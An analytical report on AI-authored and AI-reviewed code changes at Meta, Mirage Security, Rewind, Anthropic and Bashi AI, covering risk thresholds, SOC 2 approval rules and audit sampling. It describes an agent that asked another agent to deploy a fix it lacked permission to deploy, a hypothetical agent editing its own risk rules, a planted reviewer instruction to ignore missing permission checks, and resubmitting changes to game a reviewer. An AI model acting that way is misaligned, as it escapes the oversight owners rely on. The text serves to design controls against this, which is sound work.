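RADAR reduces the risk that a bug gets through because the AI author and AI reviewer share the same blind spots. Its risk score is based on past incidents, its exclusions are fixed rules, and automatic tests run the code. These checks may catch a bug that looks harmless to a language model.

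After a bot's change has passed, RADAR waits before landing it, and a person can reject the change during this delay. Meta can adjust how long the delay lasts. No response counts as approval, as it does under AWS's time limit for low-risk changes, though here the change has already passed several checks. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so people are unlikely to read more than a small fraction of them during the delay. Adams and colleagues do not report how often anyone has rejected a change this way.

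### How a source of changes earns approval

Meta reviews a deterministic codemod once, as a program, and its changes can then land without a risk limit or an AI review. This closely resembles ITIL's standard change. An AI codemod cannot have this blanket approval because its model may write something different each time, so each of its changes has to pass the risk score and the AI reviewer.

Runbooks also use a language model, but Meta gives them more freedom as they build a record. RADAR applies four conditions to each one:

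- **Record.** Over the previous 60 days, the runbook's changes must have caused no production incidents. Engineers must have rejected few of them and reverted few of them, which means undoing a change after it has landed. A minimum number must also have landed, so that the record means something.
- **Volume.** The runbook has a daily cap, from 10 changes up to 2,000. The default is low, and Meta raises it for runbooks with an established safety record.
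- **Risk.** Runbooks with strong safety records can join an allowlist, which gives them a risk limit of 50. The limit for other runbooks is 20.
- **Denylist.** Meta permanently blocks particular runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas. It also excludes any runbook with certain words in its name, such as "test", so that agents do not alter the testing system without human oversight.

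Two runbooks can therefore produce identical code and get different treatment because engineers have often had to revert the work of one of them.

Consider a change at the 30th percentile, which means that about 30% of changes look safer. What happens next depends on its source:

| Source of the change | Risk limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlisted runbook | 50 | Passes the risk check and goes to the AI reviewer |
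| Other AI source | 20 | Goes to a human reviewer |
| Human author, default setting | 5 | Goes to a human reviewer |

People face the strictest limit, probably because their work varies more than a runbook's. A runbook does one kind of job over and over, so its past results are a fair guide to its next change. An engineer might correct a comment one day and rewrite the login page the next.

Human authors go through a different process. They must have a suitable role or have committed more than ten changes in the past year, and they must belong to an on-call rotation, in which engineers take turns dealing with faults. Engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. If the change passes, the author may land it at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to skip this later review. The author can always choose to wait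 for a human review before landing the change.

### How much a clean record proves

A 60-day record is better evidence than most companies have when they pre-approve "small prompt edits", but its strength depends on how many changes it covers. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two in a thousand changes cause an outage. At that rate, a runbook with few changes can easily go 60 days without an incident by luck.

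By a standard rule of thumb, if a runbook has landed *n* changes with no incidents, its true incident rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A runbook that lands 10 changes a day reaches 600 in 60 days. Even with no incidents, its true rate could still be as high as 5 in a thousand, which is worse than the usual rate at Meta. A runbook that lands 2,000 a day reaches 120,000 in the same period, and if it has had no incidents, its rate is probably below 1 in 40,000. Rejections and reverts are presumably more common than incidents, so they are better evidence about a runbook that lands few changes.

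But rejections become less informative once a runbook qualifies. People review all its changes before then, but afterwards they mostly see the ones RADAR has already declined to approve. The record can also go out of date if Meta replaces the model that follows the runbook, because the new model may produce different code from the same prompt. The conditions Adams and colleagues list do not include restarting the 60 days after a model update.

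The daily cap limits the damage when the record turns out to be misleading. A runbook with a cap of 10 can land at most 10 faulty changes in a day. One with a cap of 2,000 can do far more harm, so Meta has to detect trouble quickly and pause the runbook, and RADAR includes a control for this.

### RADAR's results

When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720. RADAR changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

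The paper does not give the number of incidents. If other changes caused incidents at the usual rate of about 2 in 1,000, one fiftieth of that rate would be 4 in 100,000, or roughly 20 incidents in total.

Both rates are per change reviewed, but RADAR landed only 62% of the changes it reviewed, and a change that never lands cannot cause an incident. If none of the remaining 38% landed after human review, and the comparison group contains only landed changes, RADAR's revert rate per landed change would be about one half of the rate for other changes, and its incident rate about one thirty-first. These differences would still be large, but smaller than in the headline figures.

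The results also combine changes from all sources. RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week, while RADAR reviewed up to 25,000 a day, so codemods and people must have supplied most of the changes on the busiest days. If many came from deterministic codemods, the low incident rate is partly evidence that those scripts are reliable. An owner who wants to know whether AI-written changes are safe without a human reviewer needs results for those changes alone.

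### Why the incident rate would be low anyway

Meta chose these changes because they looked safe, so they should cause fewer incidents no matter who reviews them. A statistical test in the paper indicates that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it cannot separate the effect of RADAR's review from that of this selection.

In an earlier test of the risk score, Abreu and colleagues ran their best model on 181,052 changes, 305 of which had caused incidents. The half that the model ranked as riskier contained 88.5% of the incidents, so the safer half had about one eighth of the riskier half's incident rate, without any screening by RADAR's AI reviewer. RADAR's limits of 20 and 5 are stricter than a cutoff at the halfway point. It also excludes sensitive code and favours edits such as comments and formatting, which are very unlikely to cause an outage. Together these filters could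 plausibly account for much of the fiftyfold difference.

Human review may also have skewed the old data. The changes in this test date from 2023, soon after Meta declared that every change needed a reviewer. If a reviewer caught a serious bug before a change landed, the change would appear in the data as harmless. The score may therefore predict which changes are safe after a person has checked them, rather than which would be safe without that check.

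Adams and colleagues write in a footnote that experts examined all the incidents and that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is unclear, but it seems to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, it is useful evidence that removing the reviewer caused few or no extra incidents. However, the experts made this judgement in hindsight, probably about a small number of cases, and it does not cover bugs too minor to count as incidents.

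A randomised trial would be more convincing. Meta could send a random share of the changes RADAR has approved to human reviewers anyway and compare the outcomes. It has run randomised trials on code review before. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5% and assigned an extra expert reviewer to a random group of them. With the extra reviewer, the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, and reviewing time by only 0.45%.

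Incidents are too rare to be a practical outcome measure for a trial of RADAR. If human review cut the rate from 4 to 2 per 100,000 changes, Meta would need about 1.2 million changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would be much easier to count how many RADAR-approved changes human reviewers reject, and record why. A few thousand changes would probably be enough to show whether the reviewers find serious problems.

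Adams and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They write that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, that the mix of eligible changes may have shifted during the rollout, and that engineers can fix a fault without anyone recording an incident. They also warn that other companies may lack Meta's extensive automatic testing and gradual releases. Another concern is that engineers learn about the code by reviewing it, so they may learn less when changes land without human review. Adams and colleagues consider the trade-off favourable for now but say this may change as RADAR covers more of the work.

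### The relaxed threshold and the "330% reduction"

During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that relaxing the limit increased approvals without making the system less safe.

The published figures cannot confirm either half of that conclusion. They include no approval rate from before the relaxation, so readers cannot tell how much it rose. The revert and incident rates combine all 535,290 changes from before and after the relaxation, so the averages could hide a rise afterwards. Meta presumably has the separate figures. An owner considering a similar step should ask for them, along with the incident rate among changes between the old limit and the new one, since those are the changes the decision lets in.

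Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. DX's *What are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or a cut of roughly 70%. It could also mean that changes with human review take 330% longer, a cut of about 77%. Adams and colleagues also report a 35% reduction in median review time. But simple changes tend to be quicker to review anyway, so selection affects both comparisons.

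The web-hosting company Vercel reports its results more clearly. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, it says the average time to merge a pull request fell 62%, from 29 hours to 10.9, after an agent took over most of the reviews.

### More changes and more incidents

The number of incidents can also grow even when the rate per change is low. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, summarises internal Meta figures that Reuters obtained. Changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or better features rose by 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and the time employees spent fixing them rose by 70%. Tina (2026), in *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工*, adds that internal documents describe AI agents carrying out large destructive operations that a person would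 be very unlikely to attempt.

These figures cover the whole company and do not show that RADAR caused any of the incidents, but they illustrate why an owner should look at totals as well as rates. If agents submit thousands of harmless edits, the incident rate per change falls even if the same number of services break.

### Who answers for the threshold

Each organisation within Meta can set its own risk limits, choose which automated sources may land changes, and decide whether people may land a change before its review. This makes sense, because a team that runs an internal dashboard can tolerate more faults than a team that handles payments. But Meta keeps its code in a large shared repository, so a change allowed under one organisation's lenient limit could break something that another depends on.

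Adams and colleagues describe an organisation, OrgA, that set its limit for bots so loosely that the risk score effectively stopped blocking their changes. OrgA relied on the AI reviewer instead. Elsewhere, the paper gives OrgA's limits as 50 and 20, which is hard to reconcile with this description. Under the looser setting, the change at the 30th percentile could reach the AI reviewer whichever bot wrote it.

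The paper does not name anyone responsible for these choices. Abreu and colleagues had argued that at Meta's scale responsibility for what to release must fall on "the engineer writing and reviewing the code". When RACER writes a change and a language model reviews it, no engineer has done either. After an incident, the head of the organisation might blame the AI reviewer for missing the bug. The team that runs the reviewer might reply that the organisation had switched off the risk score, and both might blame whoever wrote the runbook.

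The head of the organisation is the most natural owner of the risk limit, because it determines how much risk the organisation takes. Liu and colleagues report that engineers often see the risk score as a black box. The owner does not need to understand every score, but does need to know how many past incidents fell below the chosen limit. For every code change, Meta's review tool already records the author, the reviewers' actions and the time of each step. A change to the limit should have at least as good a record, including who made it and why, because moving the limit from 25 to 50 doubles the share of code changes that can pass the risk check.

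In its playbook for AI coding, PyTorch (2026), an open-source AI project that began at Meta, planned its own version of RADAR for changes that people submit. It limited this version to maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the files in question. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the system, GreenLight, is now approving maintainers' pull requests. If one of these changes fails, its author is someone who knows that part of the code and whom the project already trusted to judge other people's changes to it.

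The playbook also covers experimental AI-generated code that nobody has read line by line, which PyTorch keeps outside its main repository. It says that "unreviewed code does not mean unowned code" and holds the person who ran the generation process accountable. RADAR's published conditions for runbooks cover their record, volume and risk, and whether they are on the denylist, but do not require a named person. Meta could apply the playbook's principle by naming an engineer for every runbook.

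## A SOC 2 policy with an AI approver and a weekly human check

Meta's risk score depends on a long record of past changes and the incidents they caused, which a small company doesn't have. Mirage Security, a software company, uses a much simpler test based on which files a change touches. It needed an approval process that would satisfy CC8.1, the SOC 2 criterion on change management, so it worked through the policy with its auditors at Richey May and published it in May 2026. According to Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*, the company's output of code changes had risen by 146% in a year, adjusted for headcount. Under the old rule, an engineer signed off every pull request, and finished work waited for review.

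### The path list and the gate

When someone opens a pull request, a script compares the changed files with a list of high-risk files and folders, and it repeats the comparison whenever the pull request changes. A single match makes the whole pull request high-risk; otherwise it is low-risk. The list includes infrastructure, the release pipeline, database migrations (scripts that alter a database's structure), the identity service, customer encryption, and the files that declare which packages the software depends on.

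A second script, the gate, controls whether the pull request can merge. A high-risk change needs approval from a person other than its author. A low-risk change needs one approval, from either a person or the AI reviewer, a Claude Opus model. The reviewer reads the changed lines, comments on anything doubtful and recommends approving the change or requesting changes. A separate step posts that recommendation as a formal GitHub review from the bot's own account, so anyone reading the log can tell its approvals from a person's.

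Any verdict other than a clear approval counts as a refusal, including "Conditionally Approve". This is a better default than AWS's time limit, under which a low-risk change can go through because nobody answered.

The default is weaker if an author can keep resubmitting a refused change. If the reviewer wrongly approves a certain bad change 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, an author who submits it ten times has about a 40% chance of getting it through. A human reviewer would grow suspicious well before the tenth attempt. A coding agent might make all ten without anyone intending to cheat, because someone told it to keep trying until the change was approved. A company that copies this policy should record refusals and send a change to a person after two or three of them.

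### A dashboard label and a dependency update

For example, an engineer renames a dashboard label from "Open alerts" to "Unresolved alerts". The edit changes one file of page text, which matches nothing on the list. The AI reviewer recommends approval, the bot submits its review, and the gate marks the pull request "ai-approved". The engineer can merge it immediately, and no colleague has to look at it until Friday.

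The same engineer then updates a charting package to its next version. The edit is tiny, but it changes the two files that record the software's dependencies, and both are on the list. The gate marks this pull request "human-review", and a colleague has to approve it. If the engineer had added the update to the first pull request after the AI reviewer approved the label, the script would have reclassified the whole pull request, removed the "ai-approved" mark and required a person's approval.

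Mirage is strict about this small edit because it brings in code that nobody at the company wrote. The pull request may show little more than a new version number, but the package could contain a serious bug or malicious code. The colleague sees the same version number, so human approval adds protection here only if the colleague also checks things like who published the new version and what it changed.

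Rewind, a company that backs up other companies' data, takes almost the opposite view of some dependency updates. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes how Rewind lets an AI reviewer approve changes on its own when it judges them low-risk. North considers updates to Rewind's internal libraries the most defensible use of this policy, because each library's tests run before any other service adopts the new version.

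Both positions are sensible, because Rewind is discussing its own code, while Mirage's rule must also cover third-party code. But the same file can list both kinds of package, so a rule based only on file paths cannot separate them. Mirage would need a second rule based on the package's name and source.

### Why a delegate must not change its own limits

Suppose the path list were itself a low-risk file, and a coding agent's change to the identity service were waiting for human review. The agent could open a second pull request that deletes the identity service from the list. The AI reviewer might well approve it, since it removes one line and breaks no tests. The first change would then count as low-risk, and the AI reviewer could approve that too. Both approvals would follow the rules in force at the time, but the AI reviewer would have gained authority over the identity service that the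 owner had reserved for humans.

Mirage prevents this by putting the classification script and its workflow on the high-risk list. The chief technology officer must approve any change to the classification rules, which makes that officer the natural owner of the arrangement. The officer is accountable for which changes go to the AI reviewer, which then decides on each one. A deputy needs to approve rule changes when the officer is on holiday or wrote the change.

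GitHub can enforce a rule like this, but only with the right settings. A CODEOWNERS file assigns people or teams to particular paths. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that requiring their approval is a separate option, so a company could list its chief technology officer as the owner of the rules and still let changes merge without that person's approval. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a newer feature that can require a particular team's approval for chosen files, such as two reviews from the security team for changes to authentication code. GitHub still recommends CODEOWNERS for naming individuals.

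The reviewer's instructions need the same protection as the path list. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot, its AI reviewer, reads its custom instructions from the branch under review. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it also means that a single pull request could remove a permission check and add an instruction to treat missing permission checks as intentional. Mirage's list covers its workflow files, which protects any instructions stored there, but instructions stored elsewhere need their own entry.

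An agent can also gain authority without editing any file. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent at the company that investigated incidents and could write up a fix but had no permission to deploy one. After a model upgrade, the agent used Slack, on its own initiative, to ask another Claude agent that could write code to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that the boundary has to cover an agent's access to other agents. A path list would not have recorded anything unusual, because nobody had changed the rules.

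Rewind's engineers can tell the AI reviewer to stop raising a type of finding they consider noise. To keep authority from growing through neglect, the instruction expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again. The AI reviewer never edits its own prompts or policy, and a person has to review every change to them.

### A harmful change in a low-risk file

A path list records where its authors expected trouble. Mirage published a condensed version of its list, which names two items in a folder of server modules, one for the boundaries between customers and one for customer encryption. If the same folder had a reports module that was not on the list, an engineer could rewrite its database query for speed and accidentally drop the condition that limits results to the current customer. Any customer who ran a report could then download every other customer's records.

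The script classifies this change as low-risk. The AI reviewer has a fair chance of noticing the missing condition, in which case the policy has worked. Otherwise, the change merges when no one but the author has seen it, and its log looks exactly like the log for the dashboard label.

Mirage makes this more likely by treating every unlisted path as low-risk, including new folders. Requiring human review for unlisted paths is safer. With Copilot, for instance, administrators choose which paths it may approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The reports module would then need a human reviewer until someone decided otherwise. The team would do many unnecessary reviews in the first few weeks, while it works out which folders are harmless.

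Assigning approval by folder is awkward for prompts, because an edit that changes refund rules and one that corrects a comma can have the same file path. If the AI reviewer can approve changes in the folder containing the returns agent's prompt, it could mistake the removal of "may" for a stylistic edit and approve the refund change. If only people can approve changes there, someone has to approve every corrected comma.

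Rewind tries to get around this by grading each change on what its review finds. More than a dozen specialised AI reviewers check the pull request, each for one kind of problem, and ordinary code turns their findings into a risk grade. To show why size misleads, North gives the example of a twelve-line migration that adds an index to a table of fifty million rows, which can lock the table and take the service down. A reviewer that looks only for leaks between customers might catch the faulty report query whatever folder it was in.

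But the grade comes from the findings, so if that reviewer misses the leak, the grade will be wrong too. It is therefore much safer to use findings to raise a change's risk class than to lower it. Rewind's policy partly reflects this: a person must approve any change to paths that touch authentication, secrets or encryption, whatever the AI reviewers conclude.

### The Friday review

Every Friday an automated job gathers the merged pull requests, and a person reviews every one that the AI reviewer approved, checking whether the rules wrongly classed it as low-risk. Mirage uses any mistakes to improve its automation, for instance by adding the reports module to the list.

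A change that merges just after one Friday's review can be live for a week before a person checks it. If merges are spread evenly, the average wait is three and a half days. That delay is tolerable for a misleading label, but a mistake in the report query could let customers download each other's data for a week.

Mirage's question also covers only whether a person should have approved a merge, not whether the merge is correct. Someone reading the faulty query might reasonably decide that report code belongs in the low-risk class and answer "no" without noticing the missing condition that made the change harmful. It would be better to ask both questions about each merge.

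The Friday review relies on the "ai-approved" marks, so it could miss a merge that lost its mark. A simple check is to confirm that every merge that week has one of the two marks.

Reading every change afterwards takes about as long as reading it beforehand, so the policy mainly saves waiting time. Rewind merges around 40 pull requests a day. In the first two weeks of results, its AI reviewer judged about 40% of them fit to approve alone, or roughly 80 in a five-day week. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one engineer most of a working day. Nobody could read every change at Meta's peak of 25,000 automated reviews a day.

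### How much a sample can find

Reading only a sample would reduce this work but could miss a misclassified change. If a week has 12 AI-approved merges, one of them misclassified, and the reviewer picks 3 at random, the chance that the sample includes the misclassified one is 3/12, or 25%. In the other 75% of cases, the reviewer will find no misclassified changes in the sample, and the bad one will still be live.

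Sampling is more useful for estimating how often the policy goes wrong over a long period, but that takes many changes. If the rules misclassify 1 change in 1,000, a random sample of *n* changes has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of containing at least one misclassified change, which reaches 95% when *n* is about 3,000. A company with 12 AI-approved merges a week would need nearly five years to reach that sample size, even if it read every one.

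These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad change they read. If reviewers notice only half of the misclassified changes they read, the company needs to review about 6,000 changes, rather than 3,000, for a 95% chance of catching one. Reviewing every change can therefore catch fewer bad changes than expected. The invented rates below compare a hurried review of every change with a careful review of a few.

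| What the reviewer reads | Total time | Chance of noticing the fault when reading that change | Chance of finding the one bad merge in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12, one minute each | 12 minutes | 20% | 20% |
| 3 at random, four minutes each | 12 minutes | 90% | 22.5% |
| All 12, four minutes each | 48 minutes | 90% | 90% |

Mirage's full review is the best of these if the reviewer reads properly. On a Friday afternoon, with 80 merges to get through, a reviewer may well end up doing the kind of check in the first row. The company could measure this by adding a few deliberately faulty changes to the Friday list, but never to the live code, and counting how many the reviewer finds. Anthropic tests new AI reviewers in a similar way, by having its security team try to get malicious changes past them.

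Anthropic also samples, and Clinton says the sample is weighted by risk. Weighting can help a lot. If 3 of the 12 merges touch server code, and the bad one is 80% likely to be among them, reading those 3 is far better than reading 3 at random. But the weights shouldn't be based on the path list. A misclassified change was marked safe by that list, so a sample weighted by it would tend to skip the changes the audit is supposed to find. Past incidents, or the number of times the AI reviewer refused the change before approving it, would be better guides.

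Rewind's early results need similar caution. When its AI reviewer approved a change that a person also reviewed, the person agreed about 99% of the time, above the 90% that Rewind had required before letting the bot's approvals count. If 99 in 100 of those changes were fine, a bot that approved everything would have scored just as well. The bot also posts its verdict on the pull request, where the human reviewer may read it before deciding. Rewind had linked no reverts or incidents to the bot's approvals, but North describes the two weeks of data as directional.

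### Whether a bot's approval should count

Since September 2026 GitHub has let companies count Copilot's approval towards the approvals a pull request needs. The feature is in public preview and is off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain file paths. If the author pushes new code after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a person's. Otherwise an author could get a harmless edit approved and then add a harmful one.

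Anthropic's course material for companies that adopt Claude is stricter: "Separation of duties holds only if branch protection requires a person's approval." Branch protection is the set of GitHub rules that a change must satisfy before it can merge. Requiring one approval is not enough, because GitHub can count a bot's. Anthropic therefore tells companies to require approval from code owners, give every path an owner, and make sure the owners are people. It also tells them to turn off the option to bypass the rules and to keep the owners' credentials away from agents.

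The difference between the two is easiest to see at a company whose policy says "every change needs one approval". Before September, that approval normally came from a colleague. If an administrator switches on Copilot's approvals, the policy's wording stays the same, but a pull request can now merge without a second person reading it. If a coding agent wrote the change, it may merge without anyone having read it. The same switch would make little difference under Anthropic's settings, because a human code owner would still have to approve.

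Under Anthropic's standard, Mirage's low-risk changes lack separation of duties when they merge, but under GitHub's they are ordinary approved changes. Mirage's own reasoning falls between the two. The AI reviewer approves the changes, and the Friday review brings in a second person a few days later. This gives Mirage a second chance to catch honest mistakes, but it is weaker against a dishonest employee, who may need only a few hours to do harm.

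Mirage's bot submits a formal GitHub approval, so a gate that only counts approvals could accept the bot's approval on a high-risk change too. Companies that copy this design need the gate to check that the approver of a high-risk change is a person, even if they reject the rest of Anthropic's warning.

Anthropic does not follow its own course advice everywhere. Clinton writes that Claude reviews and merges some of the company's code, while other codebases have strict human approval, and that Anthropic reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". This practice may be compatible with the course if Anthropic requires human approval wherever an outside rule requires separation of duties. For everything else, its practice looks much more like Mirage's policy than the course. New AI reviewers at Anthropic start in shadow mode, where they comment but a person decides, and the company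 logs the reasons for every automated approval.

Defenders of AI approval often argue that human review was never very safe. North cites the software company Intercom's observation that a person had approved the change behind every one of its past outages. That is weak evidence, because if people approved all the changes, they necessarily approved the ones that caused outages. Clinton has a better argument, based on Anthropic's estimate that its present automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had escaped whatever checks existed at the time, so an AI reviewer evidently finds things that other checks miss. The estimate supports adding an AI reviewer, but it is little help in deciding whether to remove the human one, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught.

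Rewind instead lets its bot review a pull request that another agent wrote but requires a person to press the merge button. That person becomes the engineer accountable for the change. This guarantees that the record names someone, but not that they read the code.

Some companies have rejected this approach. Built In's *How These Tech Teams Ship Faster Without Compromising Quality* reports that Airwallex, a financial technology company, requires human review of every change. "We make no exceptions, even for code by AI agents," said Andy Chow, an engineering director there.

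### What auditors and the AICPA have said

The most direct evidence that an auditor will consider an AI approver comes from Mirage rather than Richey May. It describes a discussion of the policy, which is much weaker evidence than an auditor's report, after a type 2 examination, that the controls worked for the whole period. Another auditor could also read the same criterion more strictly. Wolf & Company's view that no one should approve their own work could allow an AI reviewer, but an auditor who shared Anthropic's view of separation of duties would want a human reviewer.

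The question was still open among practitioners in 2026. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the user forum of the compliance-software company Vanta, RK asked whether anyone had passed a SOC 2 audit with no human approver for some changes, and what evidence the auditor had wanted. RK also worried that Vanta's automated test of pull request approvals might flag every merge without a human approver as a failure.

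The AICPA has not settled whether software may approve a change. *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the draft now out for consultation would expand change management from one criterion to three, while cutting the total from 61 to 50. Its summary of the draft's AI notes includes no rule on approval by software, and guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still being prepared. Until a new version takes effect, auditors will judge policies like Mirage's against the 2017 criteria and the 2022 notes.

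The AICPA is paying closer attention to SOC 2 auditors. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes extra support, from June 2026, for the accountants who inspect firms that perform SOC 2 work. The support includes an article on how promises of "fast and easy" reports threaten the credibility of these examinations. A company choosing an AI approver should therefore get its own auditor's agreement before the examination period starts, rather than rely on another audit firm having accepted a similar arrangement.

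North advises involving the compliance team from the first day, and Rewind prepared a document that matches each control to the evidence an auditor can ask for. For a policy like Mirage's, that evidence has to cover the gate and every Friday review, including the one in the last week of December.

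## A startup whose agents approved changes through the technical lead's account

At Bashi AI, a London startup that was also preparing for a SOC 2 audit, the agents had no GitHub accounts of their own, unlike Mirage's AI reviewer. Adam Manji, the technical lead, directed many Claude Code agents at once, and they used Manji's login to open pull requests, approve colleagues' changes and merge code. GitHub recorded all of it as Manji's work.

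*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that a gate protected the main branch, the shared copy of the code that releases come from, starting on 3 October 2026. Over the next two weeks, 263 changes merged into the branch, excluding automatic dependency updates, and each had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead. GitHub's records do not show whether Manji had decided to accept those changes or had left the decision to the agent.

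Manji is therefore both the study's author and the lead whose approvals are in question. Manji also manages the two engineers who answered the study's survey, chose which incidents to record, and had Claude's help with the analysis and drafting. Most of the findings reflect badly on Manji, which makes them easier to believe. But outsiders cannot check them against the agents' transcripts, which the company is keeping confidential.

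### Who opened the changes and who approved them

Bashi AI builds software that reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for investment funds. It sought a SOC 2 report because prospective clients wanted to know how it protects those documents. Bashi AI chose approval by someone other than a change's author as its evidence of control under CC8.1.

The study covers the 786 pull requests merged between 21 July, when the company created the repository, and 16 October. Manji links 657 of them to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line crediting the agent as co-author. The other 428 had no marker but came from the lead's account, and Manji counted them because agents opened nearly all of the lead's pull requests. Transcripts were available for 342 of these, and for 330 they included an agent's command to open the pull request.

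The engineering team had three people: Manji and two software engineers, who also used agents. When an engineer proposed a change, one of Manji's agents reviewed it, checked that the tests had passed and submitted an approval through the lead's account. Another agent then merged it. The 263 merges into the main branch divide as follows:

| Account that opened the pull request | Account that gave the only valid approval | Merges |
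|---|---|---|
| Lead | An engineer | 185 |
| An engineer | The other engineer | 7 |
| An engineer | Lead, with an agent submitting the approval | 71 |

The company relied on these approvals more than the 27% figure suggests. An engineer had to approve any change from the lead's account, so the lead's agents could approve only the engineers' changes. The engineers' accounts opened 78 of the 263 changes, and 71 of those 78 (91%) depended on an approval submitted by an agent. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried an agent's marker, so one agent had helped write the code and another had submitted the approval. The log showed these changes as one employee approving another's work.

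Agents may also have contributed substantially to the 192 approvals from the engineers' accounts. One engineer told Manji that review agents read each change and draft the review, and that the engineer then checks their findings and decides whether to post it. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers and could not check who submitted their approvals.

### Matching approvals to transcripts

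Claude Code saves a transcript of each session but deletes it after about 30 days. The surviving transcripts began on 14 September and filled about 2,240 files. Manji searched them for commands that approved or merged a pull request, then paired each command with the event that GitHub recorded within ten minutes, or within four hours for a script that waited for tests to finish.

Between 28 September and 16 October, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests, again not counting the dependency bot's. Each approval had a matching command from an agent. The account also carried out 317 merges, and Manji traced all but 7 to agents or to scripts that agents had written or started.

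To test the method, Manji checked 15 approval matches and 15 merge matches by hand. All 15 approval matches were right. One merge was matched to the wrong command, but the correct command also came from an agent. With no errors in 15 approvals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 18%. For example, if a script failed and Manji personally approved the change within four hours, the method could attribute the approval to the script. A few such errors would matter little, because Manji describes approval by agents as the intended way of working.

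A match shows that an agent submitted the approval, but not who decided that the change was acceptable. Manji made some of these decisions and had an agent pass them on, but left others to agents with instructions to review the change critically. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell in which of the 71 cases a person made the decision.

Manji was the owner, and the agent was a delegate. Delegating was not in itself a mistake, but the study describes no written rule for which changes an agent could accept alone. The log also named only the owner, so Manji would have had no way to pick out the agent's decisions for later review.

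The same problem affects research on how much authority agents have. Chung and Hassan's *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) analysed 29,585 pull requests from public repositories, most of them from 2025, and found that people kept almost all the power to merge. Accounts classed as agents carried out only 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total. But the study classed an account as an agent only if GitHub labelled it a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude". By that test, every merge an agent made through Manji's account would count as human.

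The logs can also make a person's decision look like a bot's. In 33 of those 54 merges, a person had completed a review before the bot merged the change, so the bot may only have carried out a human decision. Chung and Hassan acknowledge that their logs show who executed a merge but not who decided on it. Their figures are therefore good evidence of which accounts performed the merges, but much weaker evidence of what people decided.

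### Recomputing the gate

GitHub was supposed to block any merge into the main branch that lacked an approval or a passing test. Manji did not take this for granted, and wrote a check that works out from GitHub's records whether each past merge had met the conditions. It runs as follows:

1. Identify the exact version of the code that merged. Each time someone adds to a pull request, GitHub gives the new version its own identifier.
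2. Find approvals from accounts other than the author's that came before the merge. Discard any that GitHub has dismissed or that the same reviewer replaced with a later review.
3. Keep only approvals of the exact version that merged. If none remain, the merge fails the check.
4. Find the runs of the required test on that version that started before the merge, and take the one that started last.
5. Confirm that this run succeeded and finished before the merge. If it did not, or if there was no such run, the merge fails the check.

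The third step matters because an approval does not cover code that the author adds later. GitHub dismisses outdated approvals on protected branches. From 28 September to 16 October, it dismissed 106 approvals, on a quarter of all pull requests.

This strictness creates some work of little value. In 29 of the 106 cases, the only new change was an update to bring the pull request in line with the main branch. One engineer described approving again as "close to zero effort" when the change itself was the same.

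Bashi AI tightened its rules in stages. During the setup period, administrators could merge without approval, and usually did. In the transition period, which began on 28 September, the team worked under the approval rule but sometimes suspended it. From 3 October, the rule stayed in force.

| Period | Destination | Merges | Merges that met both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | All branches | 391 | 103 (26%) |
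| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | All branches | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October | Main branch | 263 | 263 (100%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October | Other branches | 10 | 4 (40%) |

During the setup period, merges lacked approval more often than they lacked a passing test. The required test had passed before 379 of the 391 merges, but 264 had no approval from another account, and another 22 had approval only for an earlier version.

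In the transition period, 18 merges failed the check. Fourteen got approval afterwards and four never did. Sixteen of the 18 went into the main branch. Most of the 18 happened during an emergency the company had recorded, while it was fixing security problems. Manji expects an auditor to treat later approval under a recorded emergency procedure more leniently than no approval, but no auditor has yet examined this evidence.

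GitHub was enforcing the same two conditions that the check tests, so if the gate worked, every merge into the main branch had to pass. This makes the perfect score from 3 October less impressive. The check is most useful for finding merges that the gate should have stopped but didn't.

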